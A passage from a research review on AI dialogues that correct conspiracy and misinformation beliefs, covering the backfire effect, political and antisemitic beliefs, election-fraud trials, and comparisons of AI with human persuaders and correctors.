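Measured against the unrelated chat, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). The dialogue was probably a little more effective, though the two might be equal. More people quit the dialogue, however, and when the researchers counted everyone who had quit as unchanged, the effects were only about 2 points apart, at 12.5 points for the dialogue and 10.3 for the message.

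This may be the most useful result for ordinary assistants, which often get only one chance to correct someone. Still, the participants in Study 2 had just written down their reasons and were paid to read the answer. The single message was also dense, with an average of 19 factual claims, compared with 44 in the whole dialogue.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on British adults across 707 political issues. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 2.9 points (41%) with one model and 3.6 points (52%) with another. These point advantages are close to the 2.8-point gap between dialogue and message in *Just the Facts*, so they don't contradict Study 2. The percentages are larger mainly because the political messages had smaller effects to begin with.

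*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation. Its two experiments, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom, each included about 1,800 Americans. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, whether people read a generic message, read one tailored to them or had a six-turn conversation. The experiments could detect differences of 2 points or more. Overall, conversation seems to add between zero and about 4 points.

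*Just the Facts* had no generic message for comparison, so it can't show how much the tailoring helped. In the trials on the Trump and Kirk shootings, Costello and colleagues found that a generic fact sheet hardly reduced belief, but the sheet listed facts about the event without answering anyone's reasons for believing. The researchers who studied political persuasion found little benefit from tailoring, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 0.4 points. But adapting a policy argument to someone's background and opinions is different from answering the reason they gave for a false belief.

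### What the AI wrote

Costello and colleagues also looked for kinds of writing associated with larger changes in belief. They had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation in Study 1 on 16 tactics, such as citing experts and telling stories, and grouped the tactics statistically into five families. Then they compared the ratings with belief change in 658 conversations from the baseline, Just-the-Facts, Concise and No Facts conditions.

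| Family of tactics | Extra fall in belief for one standard deviation more of it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 4.9 points | 2.3 to 7.3 |
| Sources and experts | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.2 |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.1 | −2.2 to 1.9 |
| Harms and empathy | −0.8 | −2.6 to 0.9 |
| Stories and metaphors | −1.1 | −2.9 to 0.8 |

These figures are correlations because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but the AI chose its tactics after reading what the participant had written. Someone with a vague theory gives the AI little to rebut and may be harder to persuade for other reasons. The AI used a smaller share of specific facts when a belief was too vague to check.

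"Facts and evidence" covers more than the number of facts, since this family also includes tactics such as offering other explanations and pointing out contradictions. When the researchers extracted about 58,000 individual claims from both studies, conversations with a larger number of specific factual claims did not show larger falls in belief. Within the baseline condition, first messages with more of these claims tended to score lower on the facts-and-evidence family.

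Belief tended to fall more when a larger share of the claims involved reasoning about what would follow if the theory were true. For example, if the Moon landing was fake, thousands of people must have kept the secret for more than 50 years. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such claims was associated with a further fall of 1.5 points, though the pattern was weaker when the researchers used the number of claims instead of their share. Belief tended to fall less when there was more moral and political commentary.

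Hackenburg and colleagues found that using more facts seemed to help. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies they tried, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more. But the study compared whole strategies, not individual conversations, so a factual approach could beat storytelling even if adding facts stopped helping after a certain point.

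Participants' own explanations are consistent with the experiment. When those whose belief fell explained why, they mostly mentioned facts, logic and answers to their particular points. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. These explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment, because people often don't know why they changed their minds, and the survey had just asked them what they found persuasive.

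Some participants whose belief had not fallen said that the AI agreed with them when it had disagreed. GPT-4o sorted the explanations and found such comments from 13% of the No Facts group and 7.5% of everyone else. It made some mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are consistent with the concern that a sympathetic correction can be too gentle to notice.

### Whose beliefs were harder to change

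The researchers tested whether the effect depended on participants' characteristics, but they chose these analyses after collecting the data, so the results call for caution. In Study 2, the dialogue reduced belief by 17.3 points among women and 8.9 among men, compared with the unrelated chat. The difference remained significant after a correction for running 12 such tests, but it was probably due to chance, since it didn't appear in Study 1 or in either of the 2024 experiments.

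There is better evidence that the dialogue had a larger effect among people who trusted AI more. In the combined data from Study 2 and the two 2024 experiments (2,594 people), the effect was 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average and 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above it.

People who said that beliefs should follow the evidence also seemed to change their minds more. In the 2024 trial, 623 participants answered questions about open-minded thinking roughly 12 days after the conversation. The effect was 12.3 points for people one standard deviation below the average in open-mindedness and 19.8 points for people one standard deviation above it. It seems unlikely that changing their minds led people to describe themselves as more open-minded, because the debunking and control groups scored almost the same. However, a Bayesian analysis found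 about equal evidence for and against a difference between the groups.

The clearest warning is about beliefs that matter to people or that their friends share. The table shows the effect in Study 2, in points, relative to the unrelated chat. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | Dialogue, low | Dialogue, high | Single message, low | Single message, high |
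|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the belief | 15.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Friends and family who agree | 14.3 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 6.0 |

The single message did almost as well as the dialogue on casual beliefs, but had only about 60% of the dialogue's effect on important or widely shared ones. The differences between these kinds of belief were statistically significant for the message but not for the dialogue. However, the researchers found no significant evidence that the differences themselves varied between the two formats, so another experiment is needed to test whether conversation works better for deeply held beliefs.

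The psychologist Kerem Oktar expected social ties to be a more serious obstacle. He told the science magazine Nautilus that information alone should not have a large and robust effect on beliefs that tie people to their families, religions or political groups, because giving up those beliefs has social consequences. Study 2 partly supports this prediction. Among the quarter of participants with the most agreement from friends and family, the dialogue still reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to control, little more than half its average effect. But the survey measured only whether people close to the participant agreed, not what the participant would lose by disagreeing with them. Participants also answered in private, where changing their minds had no social consequences.

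## Political and identity-laden beliefs, and whether correction backfires

Researchers once expected corrections of political beliefs to backfire, leaving people more convinced of the falsehood. If this effect were common, an assistant that argued with a committed partisan could do harm even when its facts were right.

### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

The idea that correction can backfire spread from *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 article by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some versions added that an official American report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before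 the invasion, but that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons before American forces arrived. Conservatives who had read the correction agreed with the statement more than conservatives who had not.

The statement is a poor measure because it combines several claims. A student who remembered only that nobody had found any weapons might conclude that Saddam Hussein must have hidden them. In a second experiment, the Iraq correction backfired only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, not among conservatives as a whole.

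Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). In five experiments with more than 10,000 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, including highly partisan ones, and concluded that none reliably backfired. An early version of their paper reported one exception, the Iraq statement, but the effect disappeared when they asked a simpler question.

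Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, offer an explanation for results that disappear like this. A question is reliable if people give much the same answer when they see it again. The researchers asked 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, and again three weeks later. About half of the participants read a correction after each first rating. Some claims were politically charged, such as a mistaken explanation of the gender pay gap, and others were trivial, such as the claim that Marmite contains meat.

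No claim had a higher backfire rate among people who had read the corrections than among those who had not. Belief rose most often for the claims with the least reliable ratings (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and the backfire rate). Someone who has never thought about Marmite may rate a claim about it 3 today and 5 in three weeks for no particular reason. If they read a correction in between, the rise looks like a backfire. Claims that people considered important or believed strongly were no more likely to backfire, although the theory predicts they should be.

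An earlier review by members of the same team had pointed in this direction. Single questions, which are usually less reliable than several questions combined, made up half of the measures it covered but produced 81% of the reported backfires. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also note that backfires attributed to people's worldviews had appeared only in subgroups, and not consistently the same ones. Researchers who check enough subgroups will sometimes find an apparent backfire by chance. The team's own participants were ordinary online survey-takers, so the results are weaker evidence about extreme believers, but most of the studies that reported backfires had used similar samples.

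In a second version of the theory, a correction backfires because repeating the myth makes it more familiar. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes an attempt to replicate one such result about vaccines. The replication used several questions for each outcome and found no backfire.

Nyhan himself came to a similar view. In *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argued that backfires are rare and that false beliefs survive because the effects of corrections wear off and politicians and media outlets keep repeating the false claims.

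### Corrections that fade or stay narrow

Corrections can lose their effect over time without backfiring. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections no longer reduced people's reliance on misinformation after a week, but they did not increase it either. The researchers saw tentative signs of a backfire among people who were sceptical of the correction, though only on some measures. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* reports that fact-checks reduced false beliefs at first, often most among the people who had been most misinformed, but that there was little evidence of a lasting effect.

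Other corrections change a belief about one fact without changing the wider opinion. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, describe an example from Arizona's 2022 election for governor. Researchers successfully debunked specific false claims about the race, but voters' general confidence in the 2020 and 2022 elections did not change. This can be rational, because someone who believes in ten kinds of election fraud and gives up one still has nine reasons for distrust.

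A risk of backfire would be a reason to design an assistant to withhold a correction, but fading is a reason to have it repeat the correction.

### Reducing a false belief or eliminating it

Researchers also disagree about whether corrections of scientific misinformation work at all. In 2023, Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis of corrections of false claims about science. In the corrected version of the paper, which combines the results of 75 studies, they conclude that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful". The average effect (d = 0.11) was not significantly different from zero.

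That average combines a correction effect with a persistence effect. Suppose people rate their belief that antibiotics cure flu at 20 out of 100. Their rating rises to 60 after they read a false article, then falls to 40 after they read a correction. The correction effect is the 20-point fall from 60 to 40. The persistence effect is the 20 points by which their final rating still exceeds their original one. Chan and Albarracin gave persistence a minus sign and averaged it with the correction effect, so these people would score zero.

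Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Nobody would average the 5 pounds lost with the 5 pounds not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. When Simmons separated correction effects from persistence effects, they averaged 0.48 and 0.39, respectively. He warns against citing either figure as a fact about corrections, because the studies differ too much for their average to mean anything.

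Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis had used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracin checked the same 52 papers for their *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) and counted only six, or about 12%, that did so.

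In their reply, Chan and Albarracin defend the average by arguing that debunking a claim means showing it to be false, not just weakening belief in it. By this definition, a score of zero means that the corrections removed about as much of the misinformation's influence as they left behind. They estimate the correction effect alone at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50) and write that they never suggested corrections had no effect.

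They also had practical reasons, since only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. Some weak or negative results seemed to be missing from the published correction effects, perhaps because researchers had not published corrections that failed, and the persistence results seemed biased in the opposite direction. The apparent gap in the correction results is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high, but averaging two biased figures that measure different things doesn't make either more accurate.

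The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Corrections of scientific misinformation usually reduce false beliefs but rarely eliminate them. The AI trials had similar results. In the first of the 2024 experiments, most people still rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher after the debunking dialogue.

The right standard depends on what the belief leads people to do. As Chan and Albarracin point out, a small reduction in belief may not change anyone's behaviour. A manager whose confidence that antibiotics cure flu drops from 90 to 70 will probably still send the email.

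### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and often accompany a dislike of Jews that rebutting a particular theory does not address. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the standard debunking dialogue on these theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The 1,224 participants were American adults who rated at least one of six such theories above 50 out of 100. One of the theories was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events.

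In January 2025, one group had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that the researchers had told to focus on facts rather than scold. The other two groups talked to it about working from home, and one of them then read a short message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The message gave no counterarguments.

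The table shows how the debunking group differed from each of the others, in points on 0–100 scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Against unrelated chat | Against chat plus warning message |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own theory | −13.1 (−15.7 to −10.5) | −9.3 (−12.1 to −6.4) |
| Favourability towards Jews, all participants | +1.0 (−0.6 to 2.5) | +0.5 (−1.0 to 1.9) |
| Favourability towards Jews, the 266 who started below 50 | +7.3 (3.5 to 11.2) | +6.1 (2.1 to 10.0) |

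Belief fell about as much as it had for the ordinary conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiments. Comparing the two columns suggests that the warning message reduced belief by about 4 points, even though calling someone's belief dangerous without giving a reason seems likely to provoke reactance. On average there was no backfire, though some people may just have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

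Attitudes towards Jews did not change significantly overall. They improved among people who started with an unfavourable view, which Rabb and colleagues take as evidence that false beliefs help cause prejudice. That is plausible, since the dialogue focused on facts and didn't appeal to empathy. But it reduced belief somewhat less among the participants most hostile to Jews.

About five weeks later, 896 people answered the questions again. Average confidence in the debunking group was 82 before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 at the follow-up. The researchers estimate that about half of the effect remained, and that it shrank mostly because confidence had also fallen in the comparison groups. When the randomly assigned groups were compared directly, the difference in belief was still significant, but the improvement in attitudes among people who were initially unfavourable was not.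 That subgroup was so small that the improvement could have faded or could have been there but gone undetected.

### Republicans and the 2020 election

The belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election is a harder test of political identity, because Donald Trump and his allies have repeated the claim for years. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments, run before the 2024 election, with Republicans who held this belief.

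The experiments compared two ways of tailoring an argument. In the information-tailored dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo answered the person's own reasons for suspecting fraud. In the values-tailored dialogue, it also had a summary of what the person had written about their values, which the researchers told it to use in its arguments without revealing that it knew them. An AI told a third group that the fraud claim was false, but the researchers had instructed it not to reason with them or offer counterevidence.

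Only the first experiment included the values-tailored dialogue, and only the second included an unrelated chat, about cats and dogs. Differences in the table are in points on 0–100 scales, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Confidence that fraud changed the result | Confidence in own specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: information-tailored against bare denial | −3.7 | −4.1 |
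| Experiment 1: values-tailored against bare denial | −2.4* | −2.2* |
| Experiment 2: information-tailored against unrelated chat | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Experiment 2: bare denial against unrelated chat | −2.3* | +0.2* |

The researchers write in their summary that both dialogues reduced confidence compared with the control dialogue (an unrelated chat) and with the bare denial. The detailed results support this only for the information-tailored version. They did not compare the values-tailored dialogue directly with the control dialogue, and its advantage over the bare denial could be due to chance.

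Adding people's values did not help noticeably. The information-tailored dialogue did better by 1.3 points on the first question and 2.0 on the second, but neither difference was significant. Given the margins of error, the values-tailored version is unlikely to have been more than about a point better. Both versions answered the person's stated claims, so the experiment did not test replacing facts with values. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that tailoring added little to political persuasion.

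All of these effects are small. In the second experiment, people who had the information-tailored dialogue rated their belief that fraud had changed the result at about 76 out of 100 afterward, compared with about 80 for those who chatted about pets. The dialogue also did not significantly change whether people expected a fair count in 2024, so its effect was fairly narrow.

Inattentive participants are probably not the whole explanation, because Costello and colleagues had found an 11-point effect on conspiracy beliefs with participants from the same survey company, Lucid. Political identity may have made these beliefs harder to change, and so may the 2024 campaign, when participants could hear new claims of fraud every day.

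Anger at the correction doesn't seem to have driven people away. In the second experiment, 14% quit the information-tailored dialogue and 15% quit the chat about pets. In the first experiment, about 15% quit the information-tailored chat, compared with 7% for the bare denial in the same format. When the researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged, the information-tailored dialogue still reduced confidence by 2.9 to 3.9 points across the two experiments.

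### Paying Republicans to learn about elections

Stagnaro and colleagues got larger effects by asking much more of their participants. In the four days before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to study either election integrity or the three branches of government. The election course had about 24 short modules on subjects such as ballot handling and non-citizen voting. Participants earned bonuses for answering questions about the material correctly, but not for changing their minds.

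The modules did most of the correcting, and an AI tutor was available to answer questions. The study therefore shows how far these beliefs can shift when people have a reason to learn the facts, but not what an AI conversation can do. The course also debunked false claims made by Democrats, such as that the Trump campaign had worked with Russian officials to alter vote tallies in 2016. This may have made the material seem fairer to Republicans, but the researchers did not test a version without these corrections.

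| Increase relative to the control group, on 0–100 scales | Immediately | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in US elections generally, all participants | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| The same, among those who started below 50 | 14.7 | 4.5 |
| Confidence in the 2020 election, all participants | 10.9 | 3.4 |
| The same, among those who started below 50 | 15.2 | 5.1 |

Unlike the dialogues, the course also raised confidence in the coming election, by 8.5 points, although the modules never discussed that election. Perhaps the 24 modules removed enough separate reasons for suspicion to change people's overall opinion.

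About a third of the effect remained two weeks later. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original view. Trump's election win in the meantime may also have narrowed the gap by raising confidence in the control group.

### Does identity block correction?

People can give up part of a belief tied to their group. Antisemitic theories and stories of a stolen election both lost some support when people saw evidence against them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports research finding that chatbots could also move voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

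Subgroup results from the course on elections support the same conclusion. Stagnaro and colleagues looked separately at 93 people who fitted a typical Republican profile: white men over 35, without a postgraduate degree, who had voted for Trump in 2016 and 2020. Their confidence in elections generally rose by 12 points, and their confidence in the 2020 election rose by 6.8. The 6.8-point rise is below the average for the whole sample, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who knew more about politics changed more than others, although some theories of partisan reasoning predict that they would be better at arguing the facts away.

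The weaker claim that identity makes correction harder is more plausible. The effects in *Dialogues on Democracy* were at most about a third as large as those in the 2024 experiments, and in *Just the Facts* the dialogue worked less well on people whose friends and family shared their belief. However, none of these trials randomly varied how much a belief mattered to someone's identity. Beliefs about elections also differ from beliefs about the Moon landing in other ways, such as how recently people have heard them and how many separate claims support them.

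### People who harden

Belief can fall on average even when some people become more convinced. The antisemitism trial's average fall of 13 points could occur, for example, if belief fell by 20 points among four fifths of the participants and rose by 15 among the other fifth.

A count of the people whose ratings rose after a correction needs a control group, because some people's ratings drift upwards in any group, as the Marmite question illustrates. If ratings rose for a larger share of people after a correction than after an unrelated chat, the correction must have hardened some people's beliefs. If the shares were equal, it might still have hardened a few people's beliefs while preventing a similar number of other people's ratings from drifting upwards.

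The election trials gave mixed results for the most committed believers, who seem the likeliest to harden when corrected. The summary of the trials reports that the strongest deniers moved the most, but the detailed results don't consistently show this. After the information-tailored dialogue, the "die-hards" became about 4 points less confident that fraud had changed the result, and everyone else about 3 points less, a difference well within the margin of error. On their own specific claims, die-hards moved more than others in the first experiment (6.2 points against 2.8) but less in the second (2.9 against 5.2). Another analysis of the first experiment found a significantly smaller effect among people who were initially more confident that fraud had changed the result.

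The strongest deniers did not harden their views on average, but the scale could hardly have shown it if some of them had, because someone who starts at 100 cannot choose a higher number. Any hardening would have to appear elsewhere, such as in their replies to the AI or what they post online afterwards.

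## Whether people accept corrections from AI more readily than from humans

An AI assistant or the company doctor could correct a manager who thinks antibiotics cure flu. If the assistant's correction worked better, it might be because people trust a machine to be impartial, because the assistant wrote a fuller explanation than a busy doctor would, or because being wrong is less embarrassing in front of software.

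Each explanation requires a different experiment. To find out whether the label "AI" matters, researchers show everyone the same words and vary who supposedly wrote them. To compare the writing, they have AI and people make their own arguments, without telling the audience who wrote each one. To study embarrassment, they have to ask people how the correction made them feel.

### The same words under different labels

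Boissin and colleagues tested whether it matters who people think is correcting them. Each of 955 participants described a belief, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The belief was a conspiracy theory for 506 participants and another claim that experts reject, such as a piece of pseudoscience, for the other 449. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". They also had the model write either neutrally or in the conversational style of a person.

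Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. The researchers also report that the data were about 518,000 times more likely under a model that ignored label and style than under one that included them. That ratio doesn't rule out a small effect of the label alone, because the second model also included every combination of label, style and type of belief, and this kind of comparison penalises a model for each term that doesn't help.

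Some participants also didn't believe the label. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

*Artificial Influence?* reports a similar experiment with 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief. They all talked to ChatGPT, but some thought they were talking to an expert or to another survey respondent who disagreed with them. Certainty in the belief fell in every group. The expert label reduced it significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, while the ChatGPT label did not. These comparisons don't by themselves show that the expert label was more effective than the ChatGPT label. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* adds that beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of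 Covid-19 vaccines were exceptions to the fall in certainty.

The label also made little difference to short messages about public policy. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The message was labeled as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or had no label. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 1.0 point less under the AI label than under the human one, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more, so a penalty much above 3 points is unlikely. The AI label mattered more among older people, reducing the increase by about 3 points. The researchers chose policies on which few people had strong views, so participants had few strong opinions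 to defend.

The label mattered more in an experiment on health. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the Covid-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them about a Covid-19 conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human labels believable, they added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

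Confidence fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by about 12.9 under the human label. It rose by 0.8 in a control group that chatted about the fire service. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better.

However, the comparison isn't fully random, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those given the human label. Nobody in the AI group could be excluded for this reason. People who suspect a trick may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 people had not changed their minds at all, the average fall under the human label would have been about 9 points, not much more than under the AI label.

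There is also some evidence from health communication that people respond less favourably to messages they know AI wrote. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an experiment where people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but preferred the agency's messages when they knew the sources.

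People can also be too generous when rating the logic of comments labeled as human. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about 3.8 regardless of the label.

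The human label made people lenient, but the AI label didn't make them unfairly harsh, since it led to much the same ratings as no label. This suggests that people will judge a well-argued correction from an AI fairly, but might accept a badly argued one more easily if it seems to come from a colleague. However, the participants had just read an introduction to fallacies and were rating strangers' arguments, which is easier to do fairly than judging an argument against one's own belief.

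What people think of a particular AI may matter more than the fact that it is an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias weakened ChatGPT's corrections. The warning also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = 0.20), so a reputation for bias could stop people from hearing later corrections at all.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

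Psychologists have found both distrust of machines and deference to them. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* defines algorithm aversion as a preference for human judgement, even when an algorithm performs better, and algorithm appreciation as the opposite preference.

Whether people are averse to an algorithm depends partly on whether they have seen it fail. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* explains that aversion is strongest after a visible error. People often expect a machine to be perfect, so they take one mistake as proof that it doesn't work, whereas they blame a person's mistake on the circumstances.

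Acceptance also depends on the task. Appreciation is more common for analytical questions, and *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* cites several studies in which people relied on AI more in objective or technical domains than in emotional or moral ones. Ballot and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found more aversion in health care when the stakes are high. These tendencies have many exceptions. For example, *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* found no aversion in two experiments on criminal cases, perhaps because people want objectivity from a court.

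Aversion can also take the form of caution. In both experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people generally took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human. In one experiment, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. Their response times fitted a model in which people wanted more evidence before either accepting or rejecting the AI's advice.

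The flu email raises a question that is both objective, which favours appreciation, and medical, which favours aversion. Much of this research also concerns advice given before people decide, whereas someone receiving a correction has already taken a position and may look harder for reasons to dismiss the source.

### AI against human persuaders

Even if an AI label makes no difference, AI might still write better corrections than people do. For several years, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found a negligible average difference in persuasiveness of 0.02, on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d.

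That average is now out of date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The results also varied widely, and the average is zero partly because AI did better in some studies and humans did better in others.

One of the seven studies paid its human persuaders for results, and AI was more persuasive than they were. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a 10-question quiz for money while chatting with a partner who argued for one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of the paid persuaders. When the partner argued for the correct answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and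 35.4% with a human.

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently resisted one of these wrong arguments, they followed Claude's later suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. This looks like algorithm aversion after an error, but the quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment.

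The human persuaders in the quiz averaged 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, so they may not have tried very hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

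| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, against unrelated chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which was not statistically significant. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

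Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down. It normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 behind to 1.6 ahead). It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by roughly half as much.

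The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, although a 300-word reply that arrives in a second strongly suggests an AI. The slower AI seemed more human but persuaded people less, so seeming like a machine evidently didn't make the AI much less persuasive. The result also fits Boissin and colleagues' view that a human expert with the same facts would be as persuasive, but few people could gather those facts quickly enough.

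A more persuasive AI is not necessarily better at correcting people. The topics were policies, on which nobody was simply wrong, and the AI models varied widely in accuracy, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less. Most of the effect also faded. Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A company doctor who knows the staff may also do better than a debater they don't know.

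### Shame, anger and self-confidence

Theories of face suggest that a correction should hurt less when it comes from a machine, because people don't lose standing with a machine. Experiments on criticism at work partly support this. In *Shame or Anger?*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 265 Chinese employees read about a worker who falls short at a task and gets negative feedback from either a manager or an AI evaluation system. The employees rated how the worker would feel on scales from 1 to 5.

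| Expected feeling | Criticism from manager | Criticism from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 3.57 | 2.88 |
| Anger | 2.05 | 2.25 |

The article gives Cohen's d as 0.78 for shame and 0.76 for anger, but these numbers appear to be the pooled standard deviations. Dividing the differences between the group means by them gives a d of about 0.89 for shame, which is a large effect, and 0.27 for anger, which is a small one. Both groups on average disagreed that Chen Yu would be angry. The participants were guessing how someone else would feel, and people who receive criticism themselves may react differently.

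Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, ran three experiments with 772 employees in China and the United States. In one of them, participants completed a real task and then received criticism of their work. Criticism from a leader caused more shame, but criticism from AI did more damage to self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the job. Li and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people see an AI's verdict as objective and so find it harder to dismiss than a boss's criticism, which they can blame on a bad mood. The damage to self-efficacy appeared mainly among people who thought they knew a lot about AI.

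It isn't clear that less shame is better. In Li and colleagues' experiments, shame led employees to withdraw from their work. But in a survey of 659 employees, Liao and colleagues found that people who felt more shame reported trying harder to improve their skills and get feedback, though a survey can't show that the shame caused the effort.

Unlike most people who correct us, a boss also has power over pay and promotion, and that power may cause much of the shame. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the supposed human was a stranger in a chat who had no such power. People found the AI label slightly more threatening to their self-image (d = 0.24) and to their freedom (d = 0.26), and clearly less neutral (d = 0.52). They gave these ratings after the conversation, and the same problem with excluded participants applies, but the chat is closer to the flu email than a performance review is.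 None of these experiments compared an AI with a teacher or a trusted colleague.

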